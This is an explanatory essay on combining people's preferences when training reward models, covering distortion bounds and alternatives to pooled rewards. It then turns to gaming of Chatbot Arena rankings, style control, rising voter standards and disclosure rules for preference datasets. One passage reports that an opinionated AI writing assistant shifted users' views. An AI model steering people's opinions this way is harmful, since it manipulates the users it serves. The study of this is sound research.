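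If people choose with some randomness, their choices reveal a little about how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values one response 1 unit more than another chooses it 73% of the time. A preference ten times as strong raises this to nearly 100%, which is only about twice as far from an even split. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that pooled fitting therefore gives too little weight to people who feel strongly.

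Their remedy is to train the reward model with a loss that counts only whether it predicted the right winner, whereas the usual loss depends on how confident each prediction was. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average value if people differ from the average symmetrically, with as many on one side as on the other at every distance. In a simulation with AI stand-ins for real users, the reward model's disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The method would not help in the Pell Grant example, where a small group has a large stake on one side, which makes the differences far from symmetric.

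Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled fitting does recover the ranking by average value if the differences between people behave like random noise of the same kind for every response. A developer might reasonably assume this about differences caused by careless slips, but not about differences over the Pell Grant.

### How far below the best can training fall?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, which is the best average value a model could have given its users divided by the average value it does give them. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average value they could have had. They assume that people value responses from 0 to 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how sharply people distinguish between responses. When β is 5, someone who values one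 response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time, and a difference of 0.2 produces the 73% mentioned above.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that β is 5, that 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, and that the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and every other at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly. The special response is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but the choices contain no sign of which one is special. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

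(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning achieves this limit. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model, they prove a weaker guarantee, the square of the same expression, or about 6.4.

The penalty can even reverse a majority preference. Suppose that 97% of people value a detailed answer at 1, a short one at 0.2 and a joke at 0, while 3% value the joke at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve a detailed answer, perhaps because a stronger model wrote most of the responses. The joke beats the detailed answer 3.6% of the time, because of the 3% who like it, and the short answer beats the detailed answer 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the joke above the short answer, although 71% of people would prefer the short answer.

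This does no harm if the language model can learn to write detailed answers, which score highest. But if it almost never writes them and the penalty keeps it that way, only short answers and jokes remain, and training pushes it towards jokes. Users then get an average value of 0.03 when they could have had 0.19. With β at 10, a similar example can make the value users could have had more than 600 times what they get, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with β.

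The example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model normally writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) predicted that RLHF would probably do better in that case.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered the question by analysing a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be. They included the size of the mismatch in the calculation. In a typical case, the worst distortion is roughly proportional to β times a bound on the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. For instance, if some response is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's own writing, the mismatch is at least 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. With no mismatch, RLHF's worst case is within a constant factor of the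 best that any method can guarantee.

The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues looked for the worst possible mismatch, while Oko and colleagues showed how the damage depends on the size of the mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that differences between users do not usually make RLHF break down. Both papers give worst-case limits, which do not show how much a typical model loses.

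For a developer, the size of the mismatch therefore depends on where the compared responses come from. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers written by OpenAI's own models, which probably kept the mismatch small. It may be larger for a developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses or copies Meta's method of asking for deliberately varied responses. A developer could limit the risk by generating varied responses from the model being trained and checking that it sometimes writes similar ones without being asked for variety.

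Nash learning's guarantee holds for any mismatch, but a better worst case does not ensure a better result every time. In the example with three responses, it would always give A, because A beats each of the other two. That is the better choice if the majority cares much more about A than about B, but B is better if almost everyone would be happy with it.

### More than one acceptable answer

All of these methods start from the question of which response is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked instead which responses are acceptable. Twenty Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects where background might affect the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the date of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

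Three participants judged each prompt and could accept any number of its three responses. On 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least one response besides the most popular one. The response in the third position was the most popular on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The study therefore shows that people often accept several answers when the format allows it, but not that the extra answers reflect cultural perspectives. With 20 participants, it also can't show whether different communities accept different answers.

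Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards the other acceptable responses. But they did not train a reward model, and a reward model can give two good responses almost equal scores. The alternative is lost later, if the language model is trained to give the higher-scoring response every time. Asking whether each response is acceptable would at least let the developer distinguish narrow wins between two good answers from narrow wins between two bad ones.

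### Ranges, sizes and adjustable seats

The main alternatives to a pooled reward correspond fairly closely to the ways in which designers handle differences between bodies.

| For bodies | For preferences | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Build for a range | Distributional reward | An estimate of how far people's views of a response differ |
| Make several sizes | Group-wise training | Groups whose members want similar things |
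| Make the seat adjustable | Personalised reward or user settings | Information about each user |

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of model on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They pooled the two kinds of choice without labelling which was which. They then ran tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher than the safe one in 25% of cases.

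Their distributional model gave a wide range of scores to responses that were helpful but harmful. When they judged each response by the bottom of its range, the harmful one won in only 13% of cases, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Like building a doorway for tall people, this protects those whom the average would serve worst. It could also make a model bland, since any response that some people dislike gets a low score. For this dataset, training on the two kinds of choice separately was a simpler remedy.

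Group-wise training resembles making clothes in several sizes. Suppose half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half feel the reverse. Any single policy gives users an average of 0.5, but a model that knows which group each user belongs to can give everyone 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if people belong to several. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

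The developer has to list the groups in advance, and small groups need a lot of data. If a group makes up 1% of users, the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total to get results as precise as those for the whole population. The groups must also help predict what people prefer. Broad demographic traits barely helped Orlikowski and colleagues predict new annotators' ratings, so groups based on them might not be useful. Groups based on what people say they want, such as brief answers, would probably work better.

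Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for going further and adapting models to each person. In an argument resembling Daniels's, she writes that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. If a model follows the majority on ten unrelated questions of style, each splitting people 60 to 40, only about 0.6% of people will agree with all ten of its choices. As with Daniels's airmen, though, most people will agree with more than half.

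Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks that depend on a user's history. But personalisation barely helped in Chen and colleagues' study of PRISM, because most people had supplied too few conversations. It seems to work when the model has a long record to learn from. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in their existing opinions or help a model manipulate them, and she proposes keeping the same safety limits for everyone.

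An adjustable seat avoids some of these problems because the pilot sets it, so nobody has to predict the length of the pilot's legs. Similarly, users can ask for brief answers or save a standing instruction. This works for preferences people know they have and can describe, but it helps less when someone doesn't know a different kind of answer is possible.

Developers have partly adopted these remedies. Chatbots now commonly offer saved instructions and memory, which adapt a single model to different users. Distributional and group-wise rewards remain research methods, and the usual documented way to train a reward model is still to pool everyone's choices.

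### When one model must serve everyone

A developer cannot always offer different versions of a model to different people. A new user has no history, a factual question should not have a different answer for each person, and a rule about dangerous requests has to apply to everyone. In these cases, someone has to combine people's views. Averaging them reduces the effect of careless choices, which might be treated as real tastes if separate rewards were trained for individuals or small groups. The results of Oko and colleagues also suggest that pooled training can come reasonably close to the best average when the compared responses resemble what the model writes.

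Ignoring how strongly people feel can even be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a method giving full weight to the strength of people's preferences could cater to whoever held the most extreme ones. It would also require developers to compare strength of feeling between people, who may use a rating scale differently or exaggerate to get their way.

A developer can still improve on a plain vote by considering how much each option would inconvenience the people who lose. A taller doorway barely affects short people, and a sentence about the Pell Grant takes richer students only a few seconds to read. In such cases it makes sense to serve the minority even though it would lose the vote. Length and tone are harder because an answer can't be both brief and detailed. The fairest solution there may be to start with the most popular style and make it easy to change.

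## Measures that decide outcomes: coaching, public rankings and professional standards

No matter how a developer combines people's choices, the resulting score may change once outcomes depend on it. A school with low test scores may lose pupils, and a company with a top-ranked chatbot may win customers. Scores can then shift because people work to raise them, or because those being measured change in response to how others classify them.

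### Working to the score

In 1976 Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Donald Fiske, wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it is meant to track. Social scientists call this Campbell's law.

In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large American school district, which they agreed not to name. The district judged its schools by a commercial test. When it switched to a rival publisher's test, third-graders' average in mathematics fell by about half a school year, but recovered within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of third-graders the old test, which teachers no longer prepared students for. The average was about half a school year lower than when the district had last used that test.

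Teachers had apparently shifted their lessons towards the content and question formats of the new test, so even without cheating, scores on whichever test was in use overstated how much mathematics pupils knew. Training a model too hard against a reward model has a similar result, except that in this case people were responding to an incentive. The researchers could detect the overstatement only because they had a second test of the same subject that nobody had practised for.

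### Changing in response to a label

The philosopher Ian Hacking called the second process a looping effect. Unlike a quark, a person may act differently after learning how others classify them, and that behaviour can change what the classification means.

One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality disorder, which psychiatrists rarely diagnosed before about 1970. On his account, patients learned from therapists, books and television how people with the condition behaved. At first a typical patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then revised their description of the disorder to match patients whose behavior the earlier description had partly shaped.

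An unfamiliar test helps to distinguish coaching from real change in response to a label. Coached pupils will do worse on it, but people who have really changed to fit a label will not, because their original score was accurate. It would still be a mistake to assume that they had the measured trait before anyone classified them.

### How votes become a ranking

Companies have more reason to optimize for their score on Arena than on any other preference benchmark. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors compare answers from two models and learn the models' names only after voting.

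Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving less weight to each vote on pairs of models that meet more often. It reports scores on the scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. It now also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. Anyone can take part, and Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters only as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

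Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's users are disproportionately developers. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. More votes would not correct a bias in who votes, as Meng's identity shows. Weighting might reduce it, but that would require data on voters' backgrounds.

### Private testing and unequal data

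Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million Arena votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see how each scored and publish only the best. For January to March 2025, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from universities.

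Entering many versions of a model helps a company get a higher top score, even if the versions are identical. If a company enters 27 identical copies and each copy's score has a margin of error of 20 points, the luckiest copy will, on average, score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. Those versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

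A company that runs its own model on Arena also learns what visitors ask, because it receives every prompt the model answers. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Old prompts help to predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

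To find out how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, 500 difficult Arena prompts with answers graded by an AI judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against a small Llama model on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
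|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

As in Koretz's school district, scores rose a lot on the practised test but did not rise on the other. The comparison is less exact, though, because the district's two tests covered the same subject, while MMLU does not measure how well a model writes answers. Some of the gain on ArenaHard may reflect better answers to the kinds of question that Arena's visitors ask.

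Meta provided a more direct example in April 2025, when it entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that was not the version it released. The experimental version ranked second, while the released version ranked around 32nd when Arena added it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

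### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Arena also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. That number came from a simulation and depended on how much the researchers assumed versions of a model would vary. By Arena's calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of the time against an equal model. This advantage fades as new votes arrive.

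Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this also supports the researchers' argument, because a company with many entries can pick the one that scored highest by chance.

New votes remove luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that best suits Arena's voters. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models to satisfy millions of people's preferences. That depends on whether the votes are a good guide to usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that they might not be, since users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, but OpenAI later withdrew it.

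The two sides also gave very different figures for open models' share of the data, largely because they defined "open" differently. Arena put the share at 40.9% and objected to the researchers' figure of under 9%, which covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' figure to 38.6%. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger, because the experiment measured performance on ArenaHard, which uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. It therefore does not show how far training on Arena data would raise a model's score with real voters.

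### Correcting for style

A company can also gain votes by making its model's answers longer or more heavily formatted. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra words count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 words than when it has 500. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

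Length had about eight times as much influence as lists, the next most important feature. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Like AlpacaEval's length control, Arena's style control may penalise an answer that is longer because it is better, such as one that reasons step by step. Style affected votes differently in search, so in August 2025 Arena left style control off by default for its search leaderboard. The correction also covers only listed features, so a model could still gain votes through flattery.

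### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Companies receive the results of private tests confidentially |
| Limit the number of private versions | No stated limit, apart from what the system can handle |
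| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also added safeguards. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has dealt with lucky scores by marking a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, if the company tested the model anonymously before release. To prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, Arena also requires a company that wants a score listed before a model's full release to confirm in writing that it will release the same version.

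Companies can still choose among many versions and receive conversation data from the tests. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes, but the current rules give no figure. Arena also sells its testing service to companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest, although there is no evidence that payment affects a model's rank.

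Since July 2026, a new model's first score on Arena may come from a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. In a test on models released after April 2026, the automated ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the human one. In its announcement, Arena calls human preferences "a moving target", so it will have to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes.

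### Do AI outputs change what people prefer?

The best evidence that people's judgements change over time comes from Arena's own records. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

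The same voters, identified by their network addresses, became harsher over time. People who first voted in 2024 were also harsher from the start than those who first voted in 2023. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Voters raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which answers they preferred.

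The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better chatbots, but the study could not test this directly. Voters may also have begun asking harder questions. The records do not include the prompts' text, but the rise persisted when Chen and colleagues looked only at easy prompts in English. Seeing a strong model did not make someone's next vote harsher, so any effect of exposure must build up slowly.

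Arena found another possible influence in 2026, when it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. They may have grown used to its style, but they may also have chosen that company's model for the chat because they already liked it. Arena now corrects for this advantage.

An experiment outside preference labelling gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

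AI text can therefore change people's opinions, and voters' standards have risen, but no study has yet shown that reading AI responses changes which of two responses annotators prefer. Neither change is a looping effect in Hacking's sense, because the people involved were not reacting to how they had been classified.

Rising standards still matter to a developer who combines labels from different years, since a response marked "acceptable" in 2023 might not have received that label in 2024. Test makers handle a similar problem by repeating some questions from one year to the next. Chen and colleagues tried an equivalent method, using votes on other models that had not changed to estimate how harsh voters were each month. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

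### Professional rules for tests and polls

Psychologists and pollsters addressed these problems by setting standards for their whole professions. In 1954 the American Psychological Association published technical recommendations for tests, written by the committee that had developed the idea of construct validity. They listed the evidence that publishers should include in a test's manual, and graded each item as essential, very desirable or desirable. The association and two educational bodies have since revised them several times, including in 2014, under the title *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*.

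Under the modern *Standards*, validity applies to a proposed use of a test score, not to the test alone. Evidence that Beta could sort recruits would not have justified Brigham's use of it to rank nations. Anyone who puts an existing test to a new use is responsible for supplying evidence for that use. American courts have consulted the *Standards* in disputes over tests, though the associations do not enforce them.

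Under the same rule, a hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would need more evidence than Arena's votes. A developer who reused an old preference dataset to train a model for a new purpose would have to show that the labels suited that purpose.

Pollsters concentrated on disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to report who paid for a poll, the exact wording of the questions, the population, how they recruited respondents, the dates, the sample size and any weighting. Its main sanction is public criticism, which it used in 2009 when the polling company Strategic Vision refused to release basic information about its polls. Disclosure lets others judge how far to trust a poll, though it does not make the poll accurate. Under such a rule, the *Literary Digest* would have had to publish its response rate in 1936.

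### What preference datasets disclose

AI researchers have proposed similar documents. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced data statements, which describe the language in a dataset and the backgrounds of the people who wrote and labelled it. That year Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, named after the documents that accompany electronic components. Datasheets cover how the data were collected, who collected them and how much the collectors were paid. They also cover any tasks for which the dataset should not be used, which is the closest equivalent to the *Standards*' concern with proposed uses.

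CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, deals specifically with annotation. It asks dataset builders how they chose annotators, whether they considered how people's backgrounds might affect the labels, how they handled disagreement, and whether they will release each annotator's labels. All three documents are voluntary, and no professional body requires them for preference data.

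No comprehensive count shows how many preference datasets report recruitment, pay, instructions and demographics. The review of 445 benchmarks counted evidence of validity instead. In 2020 R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues found that machine learning papers using labelled tweets varied widely in what they reported about the labellers. Reporting has got worse for the major language models, whose developers virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis cited in Xu, Santosh and Plank's *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

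Some research datasets have become more open. HelpSteer2 first included only average ratings, but Nvidia later released each annotator's ratings. Using HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and attributed less than a quarter of the disagreement to mistakes. Average ratings would have hidden this disagreement. PRISM and Community Alignment also include individual labels, so preference research has partly adopted the pollsters' approach.

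### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving disagreement costs more. Most of the expense comes from having several people judge each comparison. Writing down how a company recruited, instructed and paid its annotators costs little compared with a $500,000 data contract.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold some data. Some annotators in the data that Orlikowski and colleagues studied had a unique combination of demographic traits. Such a combination could help an outsider identify someone, especially if their conversations mention their work or health. Arena gives privacy as one reason for not releasing its full conversation logs. Dataset builders can reduce the risk by publishing broad age bands instead of exact ages, or by giving detailed records only to approved researchers. They can still publish summary figures on who the annotators were.

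Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and detailed instructions may reveal what a company is trying to improve. Campbell's law is another reason for secrecy, since a company that knows which prompts a benchmark uses can train for them. Testing companies face both problems, so they keep future questions secret but publish manuals with evidence on reliability and validity. Pollsters describe their samples without naming the people in them. An AI developer could likewise keep its prompts and labels private while disclosing how many annotators it used, how it chose them and how often they agreed.
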